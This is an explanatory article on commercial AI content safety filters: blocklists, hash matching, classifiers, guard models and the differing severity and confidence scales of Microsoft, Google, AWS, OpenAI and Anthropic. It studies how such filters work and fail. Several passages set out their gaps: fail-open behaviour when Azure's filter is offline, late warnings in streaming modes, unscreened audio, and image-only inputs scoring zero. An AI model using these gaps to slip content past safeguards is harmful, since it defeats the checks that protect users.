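# Content safety filters in commercial generative AI: severity thresholds, fundamental rights and third-party assessment

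## What a content safety filter is

A content safety filter is software that checks what people type into a generative AI service, what the service writes back, or both, and can block the text. It is separate from the generating model, the large language model that writes the answers. Companies also call it a guardrail, a safety classifier or a responsible-AI filter. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the proceedings of a meeting hosted by Mozilla and Columbia University, says such filters are widespread in chat applications because models sometimes produce harmful output despite being trained to avoid it.

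### From posts to prompts

Before chatbots, social media companies built large systems of this kind to police what their users posted. A 2026 history of the practice by EFF, an American digital-rights group, starts with spam filters, lists of banned words and hash matching. In hash matching, software computes a short fingerprint of a file and compares it with the fingerprints of known child-abuse images or terrorist material. Facebook announced in 2017 that it had begun using AI against violent extremist posts. A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content the company removed, AI flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. In 2020 the pandemic cut the number of human moderators just as platform use soared, and companies came to rely far more on automation.

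Some of the old tools carried over to language models with little change. François and colleagues' inventory of filters includes Perspective API, a Google service known for scoring the toxicity of online comments. Hash matching works poorly for generative models because it finds only files that somebody has already catalogued, and these models make new ones.

Between social networks and chatbots, the setting for filtering changed more than the tools did. A social network often checks a post that other people can already read, so some of them may notice if it is removed. A chatbot's filter checks one person's request before anything is published, so outsiders do not see what it blocks. If it blocks the answer rather than the question, the person who asked does not see the blocked text either.

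### One request through a chatbot

Suppose a novelist asks Copilot, Microsoft's consumer assistant, for a scene in which one character stabs another. Microsoft (2026) describes in a public transparency note how Copilot handles such a request. The prompt, the earlier conversation and the system message (the company's standing instructions to the model) first go through several input classifiers, which are programs that sort text into labelled classes. If the classifiers let the prompt pass, Copilot decides whether the request needs a web search and which language model to use. The model then writes the scene, and output classifiers check it for harmful content. If they find none, Copilot shows the scene to the novelist.

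The filter can therefore stop the scene at either the prompt check or the response check. The prompt check covers only the request for a stabbing scene, which might lead to a page of ordinary crime fiction or to something much nastier, while the response check covers the finished prose.

The filter often examines more than the user typed, so a paragraph in someone else's document can trigger a block. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that the checks cover everything the model reads, including web search results, files and stored memory.

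Services also differ in what they do after a block. Many show a fixed message. When Copilot's classifiers detect signs of suicidal intent, Copilot ends the conversation and shows crisis lines. Anthropic reruns many blocked requests on a less capable model and, in its own apps, tells users about the switch.

### Blocks, refusals and suspensions

A block occurs when the filter stops content, while a refusal occurs when the model declines a request because its developer trained or instructed it to decline requests of that kind. Either can happen without the other. The model may write a stabbing scene that the filter then blocks, or the filter may pass a prompt that the model then refuses.

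Models seem to prevent much harmful output themselves by refusing requests. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, a study from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) sent 1,250 test prompts to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, with the external filter switched off. Although the prompt set was deliberately rich in harmful content, human labellers judged only 46 of the responses harmful. The researchers offer a plausible but unproven explanation that a modern model already declines or safely handles most harmful requests, leaving the filter to catch only the rest.

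Suspension differs from filtering in that it applies to a person rather than a text. Microsoft may suspend Copilot users, temporarily or permanently, after serious or repeated violations. On its cloud platform, Azure, Microsoft also monitors how often a customer's prompts and responses contain harmful content and how severe that content is, and authorised employees may read flagged material. The filter's results can therefore inform a decision about an account, but the filter itself does not suspend users. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that an on-screen notice that an extra check is running does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

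These events can look identical to the user. François and colleagues note that when a filter blocks something, many popular chatbots show a stock apology saying they cannot help with the request, and a model that declines on its own may use much the same words. The business that built the application gets better information and decides what the user sees. Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, returns an error that identifies the category behind the block. According to *Safety settings*, Google's guide for developers who use its Gemini models, the developer receives an error code but never the blocked content.

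The labels are not much help even to developers. Anthropic's programming interface marks a classifier's block as a "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write instead, in another Anthropic guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, that both are marked "refusal" and that a separate category field identifies the classifier responsible. The two accounts conflict, but on either one, a developer's count of "refusals" includes classifier blocks and possibly some of the model's own refusals.

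Some blocks are invisible to the user. Bricken and colleagues describe an option that automatically passes blocked requests to a second model. If the classifier acts before the first word appears, a streamed reply opens with the second model's answer, and the developer can detect the switch only from the usage record that accompanies the response. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's moderation classifier checked every response before it reached a participant's browser. When the classifier flagged a response, the researchers drew new ones until one passed, and participants saw only that one.

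### The four outcomes

Filters look for particular kinds of content, called harm categories. Azure OpenAI's default settings assign severity thresholds to four of them: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Within each category, the filter gives a text a grade or score. Depending on the company, this measures how serious the harm is or how likely it is. The blocking threshold is the grade or score at which the filter blocks the text. Azure OpenAI's default is medium for both prompts and responses.

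A filter over-blocks when it stops content that the policy or the law would allow, and under-blocks when it lets through content that the policy or the law forbids. The result can depend on which standard is used. For example, a company may ban sexually explicit content from its service although the law lets adults read it. A filter that stops such a passage is correct under the company's policy but over-blocks under the law.

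When a filter only decides whether to block, each decision has four possible outcomes. Hu and colleagues counted these outcomes for Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's commercial filter. They ran their 1,250 responses through it, set to block at medium severity, and compared its decisions with the human labels.

| Human label | Filter blocked it | Filter let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
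| Harmful | 16 (correct block) | 30 (under-blocking) | 46 |
| Harmless | 104 (over-blocking) | 1,100 (correct pass) | 1,204 |
| Total | 120 | 1,130 | 1,250 |

Three measures can be calculated from the table. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter blocks, here 16 of 46, or 35%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks, here 104 of 1,204, or just under 9%. Precision is the share of blocked items that were harmful, here 16 of 120, or 13%. The filter blocked six or seven harmless responses for every harmful one.

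A single accuracy figure would hide most of this. The filter decided correctly on 1,116 of 1,250 responses (89%). A filter that never blocked anything would have scored 96% on the same responses, because only 4% of them were harmful.

These figures don't measure Microsoft's error rates in daily use. Annotators wrote the prompts in English and aimed them at the four harm categories, so the harmless responses probably include far more borderline text than ordinary conversation does. "Harmless" here also includes responses that the labellers graded low rather than safe. The set contains only 46 harmful responses, so catching one more would have raised recall by about two percentage points. Precision is especially hard to apply to other settings because it depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, which was 3.7% in this test.

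### Who sets the rules

Several parties decide what counts as harmful and where to set the threshold. The first is the model's developer, which writes a usage policy, trains the model to refuse some requests, and may impose some checks that customers cannot adjust. Google, for example, always blocks content that endangers child safety.

The company that hosts the model in its cloud adds its own settings, and the defaults differ between hosts. Microsoft sets its filter to medium by default. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because it considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. Hosts also limit how much customers can change these settings. In early 2025, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, any customer could move the severity thresholds but needed the company's approval to turn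 the filters partly or fully off.

Within those limits, the business that builds the application makes its own choices. Google gives the example of a video game maker who accepts more content rated as dangerous because the game calls for it. A builder can also add its own filter. Singapore's government offers its developers *LionGuard 2* (2025), a small filter for both prompts and responses, trained on local usage. In one demonstration, it flagged unsafe content in Singaporean slang that had got past both the model's own training and OpenAI's moderation classifier.

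Law takes precedence over all of them, though it seldom specifies a threshold. US law requires Microsoft to report apparent child sexual exploitation imagery that users upload to Copilot. Australia's Parliament has passed a "digital duty of care" that makes chatbot providers and others responsible for protecting users from seriously harmful material, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*.

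In Europe the main statute is the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, which governs online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties fall on the largest services, including very large online search engines, which are search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as such. The Commission gave ChatGPT that status on 31 August 2026 on the basis of its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the added duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, users' well-being and fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case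 for extending the risk assessment to ordinary chat that never searches the web, but regard the question as open.

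## How a filter processes a prompt and a response

Most commercial filters combine several programs. The simplest compare a text or an image with a list of forbidden items. Others estimate whether unlisted content resembles content that people have judged harmful.

### Word blocklists

A blocklist program searches a text for words or phrases entered in advance and reports any match. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, includes one in its Bedrock Guardrails filter. This word filter looks for exact matches, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Customers can switch on a ready-made list of profanities or add their own terms, such as competitors' names. Microsoft also supplies a profanity list and lets customers upload their own lists. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to consider blocking keywords and web addresses linked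 to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Blocklists are fast, and when one stops a prompt, the developer can identify the word responsible. But they don't account for meaning. A list containing "bomb" would stop "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!", one of Microsoft's examples of harmless text, and would miss a threat of violence that used none of the listed words. For data with a fixed format, such as account numbers, AWS lets customers describe a pattern instead of an exact string, and the filter can mask the matching characters rather than block the whole text.

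### Matching known images

Hash matching applies the same idea to files. According to Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026, Bing checks images that users upload to search with or to turn into new pictures by computing fingerprints with two methods, MD5 and PhotoDNA. Any change to a file completely changes its MD5 fingerprint, so MD5 finds only exact copies. PhotoDNA is a perceptual method, which gives similar fingerprints to pictures that look alike. OpenAI notes that perceptual matching can find a known image even after resizing or compression.

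The lists of fingerprints come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Microsoft's analysts review the images behind the fingerprints they receive, because a wrong entry would lead to a false accusation every time somebody uploaded that picture. If an upload matches a fingerprint, Bing keeps it out of Microsoft's systems, returns no results and reports the available information to law enforcement.

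OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes a second check, a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn, for newly made images that are not on any list. US law forbids possessing or creating CSAM even for testing, and OpenAI says this makes it harder to validate its safeguards. Error rates for the most serious content are therefore among the hardest to measure.

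General-purpose filters cannot replace dedicated tools for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Microsoft tells customers that they cannot use Azure AI Content Safety to detect illegal images of children. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to its ordinary moderation model, and offers approved organisations a separate image classifier instead.

### Trained classifiers

To build a traditional classifier, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and a model learns to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier is never given the policy. It infers the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

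The classifier takes in a text or an image and returns a result for each harm category. OpenAI's moderation service gives each category a score between 0 and 1, which measures the model's confidence, not how serious the harm is. A still from a war film, for example, scores above 0.8 for violence. The service also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category and one for the item as a whole. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) notes that OpenAI does not reveal the score at which a flag switches on. Microsoft's main classifiers instead return one of four severity levels, while its optional detectors for copyrighted text and similar problems return only yes or no.

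Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives an example in which a developer instructs a Gemini model to be as mean as possible, asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, and sets every category to its strictest threshold. In one sample result, the answer scores 0.72 for harassment and close to zero in the other three categories, and the filter blocks it. This looks like over-blocking, because Google defines harassment as abuse aimed at another individual and the prompt asks for insults aimed at the universe. Two other sample results for the same prompt have harassment scores of 0.46, which the filter also blocks, and 0.0003, which it lets through. Google does not explain why the scores differ. The model may have written a milder answer in the last case, or the samples may come from different versions of the filter. Either way, a developer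 can't learn much about how often the filter will block a prompt by trying it once.

Traditional classifiers are quick and cheap to run, but changing the policy requires collecting new examples and retraining them. They can also flag a text because of its subject, regardless of what it says about that subject. OpenAI warns that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content the model is declining to provide.

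### Guard models

A guard model is a language model that judges whether content breaks a safety policy. Guard models can be hard to distinguish from classifiers, since OpenAI built its current moderation models on GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). Some newer guard models are easier to tell apart from classifiers because they read the policy each time they are used.

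OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes two inputs, a policy and the content to judge, and returns a verdict with its written reasoning. A gaming forum could give it a rule against discussing cheats and rewrite the rule the next day without retraining the model. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or fast-changing harms, and for developers who have too few examples to train a classifier.

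A model that reasons about every message can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples, and it is slow and uses a lot of computing power. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore first runs small classifiers to pick out anything that might be relevant, and passes only that material to a larger internal model called Safety Reasoner. The small classifiers need high recall, because anything they miss never reaches the larger model. Even with such measures, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all the computing power in some of OpenAI's launches in 2025.

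Other guard models, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, learn from labelled conversations to classify text as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training rewards a model for finding telltale phrases. The researchers showed guard models three versions of a request for credit card details, revealing each a little at a time, and tracked the estimated probability that the request was unsafe. The words "credit card details" largely determined the classification, and moving them to another part of the sentence could reverse it. Three prompts only illustrate the problem, but the conventional models were also overconfident on larger test sets.

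Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, turns the question round. A conventional guard model estimates the probability of the label given the text. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be under each label and subtracts:

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A score above zero means that "unsafe" explains the text better than "safe". Every word contributes to the score, so a single phrase should be less likely to determine the result. LLaDA-Guard had the best average rank of the models compared on seven test sets. Its calibration error, roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard.

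### The categories compared

The large providers categorize harmful content differently. The table shows the categories that Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI list for their filters, but omits extras such as checks for factual errors.

| Kind of content | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on groups | Hate | Hate speech | Hate | Hate; hate/threatening |
| Attacks on individuals | Part of hate | Harassment | Insults | Harassment; harassment/threatening |
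| Sexual content | Sexual | Sexually explicit | Sexual | Sexual; sexual/minors |
| Violence | Violence | No separate category | Violence | Violence; violence/graphic |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | No separate category | No separate category | Self-harm; self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions |
| Crime and dangerous activities | No separate category | Dangerous content | Misconduct | Illicit; illicit/violent |
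| Attempts to get round the safety rules | Separate detector | Jailbreak | Prompt attack | None |

The novelist's stabbing scene falls under the violence category at Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Google has no violence category. Its closest category, dangerous content, covers text that promotes or enables harmful activities, so a scene that merely describes a stabbing may not fit any of Google's categories.

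Categories with the same name can also cover different things. Microsoft counts attacks on a person's body size as hate. OpenAI limits "hate" to hostility based on a list of characteristics such as race, religion and disability. The list does not include body size, and OpenAI treats hostility towards any other group, such as chess players, as harassment. This makes it hard to compare how much hate speech different companies' filters catch.

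### Filters that customers can and cannot adjust

Customers can adjust most of these categories. On Azure, they choose the severity at which the filter blocks content in each category, separately for prompts and responses. AWS lets them set a filter strength for each category and describe other topics to block, so a bank, for instance, can bar requests for illegal investment advice. According to Microsoft, no filter is available for some types of model hosted on Azure.

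Google Cloud has two filters that are always on, one for CSAM and one for sensitive personal information. Each has its own code, so a developer can tell its blocks from those of the adjustable filters. Microsoft instead places CSAM at the top severity level of its ordinary sexual category. Every setting blocks that level unless the customer has permission to switch blocking off.

OpenAI's moderation service sends scores to the developer, who decides what to do with them; the service itself blocks nothing. Separately, OpenAI runs its own checks for CSAM, including in applications that other businesses build on its models. When a user of such an application tries to generate or upload CSAM, OpenAI notifies the developer, and it bans developers who fail to fix a persistent problem.

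Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models, but users can change what happens when a request is blocked. According to Anthropic, if a user turns off automatic switching to another model, a block pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a less capable model. Only selected organisations can use Claude Mythos, the same underlying model with some of the classifiers removed.

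### What happens after a flag

When Azure's filter blocks a prompt, the application receives an HTTP 400 (bad request) error. When it blocks a response, the request still counts as successful, but the answer comes back empty, or occasionally cut short, with "content_filter" listed as the reason it ended. According to Microsoft, an application that requests several alternative answers may lose one and keep the rest.

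Google's two developer services handle a blocked response differently. The Gemini API returns a 400 error whether the problem is in the prompt or the response. Google Cloud returns an empty response with the scores for each category. The Google Cloud filter sends no feedback to the model, so the application has to make any second attempt.

Consumer products have gentler options. Microsoft lists three for Bing: withholding the generated answer, steering the user to a different topic, and sending the user from AI search back to ordinary web search, where they can still look for information on the subject. AWS customers write the message that users see when the filter blocks something.

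Anthropic often hands flagged requests to a weaker model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests instead. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate differed greatly between users, because most requests related to biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, so a biologist could expect to trigger the classifiers far more often than a novelist.

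The rules have since become more detailed. Anthropic now sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and gives no substitute answer to people trying to extract the model's private reasoning. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Changing back may trigger another switch, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. Outside Anthropic's apps, developers have to set up the switch themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells them to expect a normal response, not an error, when a request is blocked, so software that checks only for errors would miss the block.

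If Azure's filter is offline or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The only sign is an error message in the response, which Microsoft leaves developers to check for. OpenAI's moderation results can also contain an error in place of the scores. An application that treats missing scores as a clean result would let all content through during a fault.

### Checking an answer as it is written

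Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying the words as the model produces them, which makes output filtering harder. A filter can check the complete answer in context, but then the user sees nothing until the answer is finished. If the filter checks fragments instead, it has to classify the start of a passage without the text that follows.

Cloud providers let customers choose whether the filter scans text before users see it or while it is being displayed. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which the filter holds back each chunk of text until it has scanned it, and an alternative in which the user receives chunks immediately while the scan runs in the background. In the alternative mode, harmful text can appear on the screen before the filter blocks the rest, and AWS cannot mask personal information. Azure has the same two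 options, and Microsoft states that the warning in its faster mode can arrive up to about 1,000 characters late. That is some 150 to 200 English words, enough for the novelist to read a good part of the stabbing before the filter stops the scene.

OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only when the answer is complete, so a developer must either hold back the whole text until then or show it unchecked. If a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI can delay that user's stream while it runs further checks of its own, and no text appears if the answer fails them. OpenAI also warns some developers that a cybersecurity error may arrive in the middle of a stream. Anthropic's streaming classifiers can likewise end an answer partway through, and the customer still pays for the text Claude had written by then.

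Images and video can go through a similar process. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to evaluate output step by step and block unsafe results in real time for its image generator and its video model, Sora 2.

### Images, audio and long conversations

Microsoft grades images in the same four categories as text, but by default it blocks images at a lower severity level than text. OpenAI's moderation model also accepts images, but only six of its thirteen categories apply to them. If a developer submits an image without text, the model returns zero for the other seven. A racist cartoon submitted this way therefore scores zero for hate, and a developer who had not read the documentation could mistake that for a finding that the image is harmless.

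Audio has the largest gap in filter coverage. OpenAI's moderation model does not classify audio, and Microsoft does not apply its filter to the inputs or outputs of audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. A developer can transcribe a recording and send the transcript through a text filter, but this discards tone of voice and other nonverbal sound.

A filter does not always read a whole text or conversation at once. Microsoft's standalone text service accepts up to 10,000 characters at a time and tells customers to split anything longer, which can separate a violent passage from the chapter that explains it. AWS lets developers check only the user's own input and skip earlier messages, search results and standing instructions. This prevents old material from triggering the filter again, but a question like "how much would I need?" is unclear without the earlier messages.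 AWS also does not check the model's reasoning text.

Agents, which are models that can use tools such as a search engine or an email account, give a filter more to check. Microsoft's filter can scan at four points: the user's request, the instruction the agent sends to a tool, what the tool returns, and the final answer. The two tool checks were still in preview in mid-2026. If a business gives an agent its own filter settings, these entirely replace the settings of the underlying model. If the new settings leave out tools, the filter still scans requests and answers, but not what the agent sends to its tools or what they return.

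### Languages

Microsoft trained and tested its four main text classifiers on eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says the service can work in many others but that the quality might vary, and it tells customers to do their own testing. The list includes six of the EU's 24 official languages and omits the other 18, such as Polish, Dutch and Swedish. Microsoft also says that some additional features, including the one that recognises copyrighted text, work only in English.

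OpenAI reports that its 2024 moderation model was more accurate than its predecessor across forty languages, but a filter can improve in a language and still perform much worse in it than in English. A filter that supports a language may still not cover its local varieties. Microsoft lists English as a supported language, for example, yet Singapore's government trained its own filter on Singaporean usage.

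### When the filter changes

Google Cloud ties each adjustable filter to a model version. It does not update the filter for a model it has already released, though it may give a future model a different one. A developer's test results therefore hold for as long as the developer keeps the same model, but any faults the tests found also remain. Moving to a newer model may also change the filter, which makes it harder to tell whether the model or the filter caused a rise in blocked answers.

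OpenAI, by contrast, plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns developers who have set their own cut-off scores that they may need to recalibrate them. AWS lets customers save numbered versions of their settings, but this doesn't necessarily freeze the underlying classifiers.

The same model can have different filters on different platforms. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier for the Fable models on 6 August 2026, the change applied first to its own apps and developer platform. Customers who used the same models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for it.

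## How providers grade harm: severity, probability and confidence

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all have a grade called "medium", but they define it differently. At Microsoft, it means the content would do moderate harm if somebody saw it. At Amazon, it means the classifier has moderate confidence that the content belongs to a harm category, however severe the content is. Google uses the word in both senses. OpenAI returns a number instead.

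### The scales

Microsoft grades text from 0 to 7 by the severity of the consequences of showing it. A shorter scale merges neighbouring levels, so 0 and 1 become safe, 2 and 3 low, 4 and 5 medium, and 6 and 7 high. The shorter scale loses some detail. For example, it rates as medium both a claim that victims of abuse deserve to be hit, which is Microsoft's example of level 4 violence, and advice to go to another city and kill a stranger, which is its example of level 5.

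Amazon's four grades are none, low, medium and high, and AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines them as levels of confidence. The filter can classify one sentence as hate with high confidence, violence with medium confidence and an insult with low confidence. *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* defines hate as ranging from criticising people because of their identity to dehumanising them. If the classifier is equally confident about both, they get the same grade. AWS defines violence as language that glorifies or threatens physical injury, so on a strict reading the novelist's stabbing scene, however bloody, counts as violence only if it glorifies or threatens injury.

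OpenAI's confidence scores don't measure severity either, but *Moderation*, its guide to the classifier, lists separate categories for some of the worse kinds of content. The war-film still that scored above 0.8 for violence scored only 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service did not flag it in that category. An obvious but harmless scuffle could score as high for violence as the still. Developers find the scores confusing. One asked on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, whether a sexual score of 50% means pornography or a woman in a short skirt. It could mean either, because the score does not measure explicitness.

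It is also unclear whether the scores can be read as probabilities. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's software documentation, describes them as calibrated probabilities. If that were right, about 70 of every 100 items that scored 0.7 would belong to the category. OpenAI's own guide states only that a higher score means higher confidence.

Google's developer service grades only the probability that content is unsafe, while Google Cloud, its service for businesses, scores probability and severity separately.

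| Service | What the grade measures | Scale | Meaning of "medium" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Severity | 0 to 7, or safe to high | Moderately harmful |
| AWS | Confidence | None to high | Fairly likely to be harmful |
| Google (developer service) | Probability | Negligible to high | Fairly likely to be harmful |
| Google Cloud | Probability and severity | Two scores from 0 to 1, each graded negligible to high | Either, depending on the score |
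| OpenAI | Confidence | 0 to 1 in each category | No such grade |

The names of the settings are also inconsistent. On AWS, "high" filter strength is the strictest setting and blocks content that the classifier links to a harm with even low confidence. On Azure, a "high" threshold is the most lenient setting apart from off, because it blocks only the most severe content. One table in Microsoft's own guide correctly describes what each threshold blocks but wrongly labels high "most restrictive" and low "least restrictive". In Microsoft's tools for Windows developers, "low" is the strict setting, since it allows only content graded 0 or 1.

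### Two robots and a blocked answer

Google explains the difference between probability and severity by comparing two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". It suggests that the first might be more likely to count as unsafe, while a developer might consider the second more severe.

Google gives no scores for the pair, so suppose that a classifier rates the punch high for probability and low for severity, and the slashing low for probability and high for severity. If a developer set the filter to block only content rated high, Google's developer service would block the punch and allow the slashing, because it filters by probability alone. A filter based only on severity would do the opposite. Google Cloud's default method would block both, because it blocks content if either score reaches the threshold.

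Google Cloud also publishes the scores for a sample answer that its filter blocked as dangerous content. The classifier rated the answer very likely to be dangerous, with a probability score of 0.95 (high), but only moderately severe, with a severity score of 0.43 (medium). If a developer blocked only high grades, the filter would still block this answer because of its probability grade.

Google calls this default method "severity", which is misleading because either score alone is enough for a block. Adding a severity score can therefore only increase the number of blocks, and an answer that is almost certainly harmful but only mildly so is still blocked. A developer might prefer to multiply the two scores, as an insurer multiplies the chance of a claim by its cost, which would give 0.41 for the sample answer. But this requires the setting that returns scores without blocking anything, which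 is not available to all customers.

The same sample answer has a hate speech probability of 0.11, graded negligible, and a hate speech severity of 0.28, graded low. The severity score is hard to interpret because the answer probably contains no hate speech. Google defines severity as how harmful a response *might* be, so the score may describe how bad the hate speech would be if there were any. Under Google's stated rule, the strictest hate speech threshold would block this answer too.

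The two scores also use different cut-offs for the same label. In Google's example of insulting the universe after stubbing a toe, the harassment probability of 0.72 and the harassment severity of 0.31 are both "medium". Google Cloud's web console, unlike its programming interface, offers only probability.

### Microsoft's definitions

Microsoft explains its grades in far more detail than the other three companies. The table summarizes Microsoft's definitions for text in three of the four categories.

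| Level | Hate | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Related words in education, news, history, science and similar contexts | The same, plus hunting and technical details of guns | The same, plus first aid and accidents |
| Low | Stereotypes and prejudice; general insults; slurs quoted in research or dictionaries; praise or defence of a group | Fiction that does not glorify violence; personal experiences; biased opinions about violence | Suicide in fiction; personal experiences, including seeking professional help; extreme dieting |
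| Medium | Bullying and dehumanising language; denial of the Holocaust, slavery or colonisation | Graphic scenes; threats; blaming victims; instructions for violent acts; neutral references to genocide or mass shootings | Mocking victims; wishes or fantasies about suicide; seeking or giving instructions for self-harm |
| High | Calls for violence against a group; extremist recruitment; glorifying genocide or Nazi symbols | Terrorist propaganda; planning attacks; references to forced labour or stalking | Instructions for suicide; praise of suicide |

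These definitions describe how the filter is meant to grade content. The classifier may grade a particular sentence differently, and Microsoft does not report how well the grades match the definitions.

### Hard cases: hate and violence

A textbook might contain the sentence "The Nazis murdered six million Jews in the Holocaust." Microsoft lists historical references to the Holocaust as medium severity under violence, even when they neither endorse nor glorify it. It also lists history and education as safe contexts in the same category, so the sentence fits both the safe and medium levels. Under hate, Microsoft lists Holocaust denial as medium. Azure blocks at medium by default, so a filter that applied the medium entries literally would block both the textbook sentence and Holocaust denial.

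The entry is probably not a mistake, since Microsoft's definitions for images also put genocide in historical and educational settings at medium. The grades differ on another 0 to 7 scale, which Microsoft uses for a tool that tests the output of customers' applications. On that scale, Microsoft grades factual accounts of a social group's history as low under hate. Under violence, it lists content "describing" mass killings as high, although the wording doesn't make clear whether this applies only to very gory descriptions.

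On the filter's scale, content that merely refers to forced labour is high severity in the violence category, while instructions for killing someone are medium. Read literally, the scale rates a charity's report on child labour as more severe than advice on how to commit a murder.

In its hate category, Microsoft rates content that praises or defends an identity group as low severity rather than safe. Its full scale puts this content at level 2, the same as "I hate you", and its examples of low-severity images include the "No Hate Speech" movement. The rating seems to reflect how emotionally charged the content is as well as how harmful it is. A children's app that blocked everything rated low or higher could therefore block a campaign against racism.

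The example of medium-severity hate is a statement that old people should not get jobs, especially with computers, and belong in nursing homes. It would also fit the definition of low severity, which includes discrimination and stereotypes. If the writer also claimed that the young are superior, it might reach high severity, which includes claims of superiority that justify exclusion.

The novelist's stabbing scene is low severity if it is fiction that doesn't glorify violence. It could become medium if the prose is graphic or the killer is sympathetic, since Microsoft also lists texts that show perpetrators in a positive light as medium. To grade the scene correctly, the filter has to recognise that it is fiction. Many of the distinctions between safe, low and medium depend on context, but Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety says the service might be unable to take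 context into account.

### Hard cases: self-harm

Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide and asks for advice. Microsoft grades wishes and fantasies about suicide as medium. The message "I keep wishing I were dead" could therefore get a higher grade than one that describes similar feelings and asks for help. The default filter would then block only the message that doesn't ask for help, even though its writer may well be in greater danger.

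This ranking makes more sense on a social network than in a chatbot. Microsoft grades severity by the consequences of showing content to people, and a post about wanting to die could affect vulnerable readers. Other people don't normally see a chatbot prompt. For the person who wrote it, the chatbot's response matters most, and the severity grade doesn't measure that.

The levels also overlap. Personal experiences of self-harm appear in the definitions of both low and medium. Requests for instructions on extreme and unhealthy weight loss are low, while requests for instructions on self-harm are medium, even though Microsoft counts eating disorders as self-harm. Microsoft's scale for testing applications puts "ideation about self-harm" at medium, which seems to include the message that the filter's scale uses as an example of low.

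### What the grades measure

Microsoft's scale mixes four possible meanings of severity: how explicit a text is, whether its author intends harm, whether it endorses harm, and how much damage it is likely to cause. Explicitness matters most in the sexual category, where Microsoft rates a remark about two people reaching orgasm as medium although nobody is hurt. It rates a threat to blow up a hospital as high in the violence category even though the threat contains no gore, presumably because of the intent and the possible damage. Endorsement alone counts for less. For example, Microsoft rates the claim that physical punishment does children no harm as low.

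OpenAI ranked violence differently from Microsoft when it built an earlier version of its moderation service. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes two levels of undesired violence, with threats and support for violence at the lower level and extremely graphic violence at the upper. A gory horror scene would outrank a death threat under this scheme, whereas Microsoft lists threats as medium and fiction that doesn't glorify violence as low. OpenAI's ranking for hate is closer to Microsoft's, with calls for violence above derogatory stereotypes.

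Confidence scores do not avoid these choices, because somebody still has to decide where each category begins. The scores may also follow severity to some extent, since a classifier is likely to be surer about an extreme example than a borderline one. A high score will therefore often go with serious content, though not always, as the war film and Google's sample answer show.

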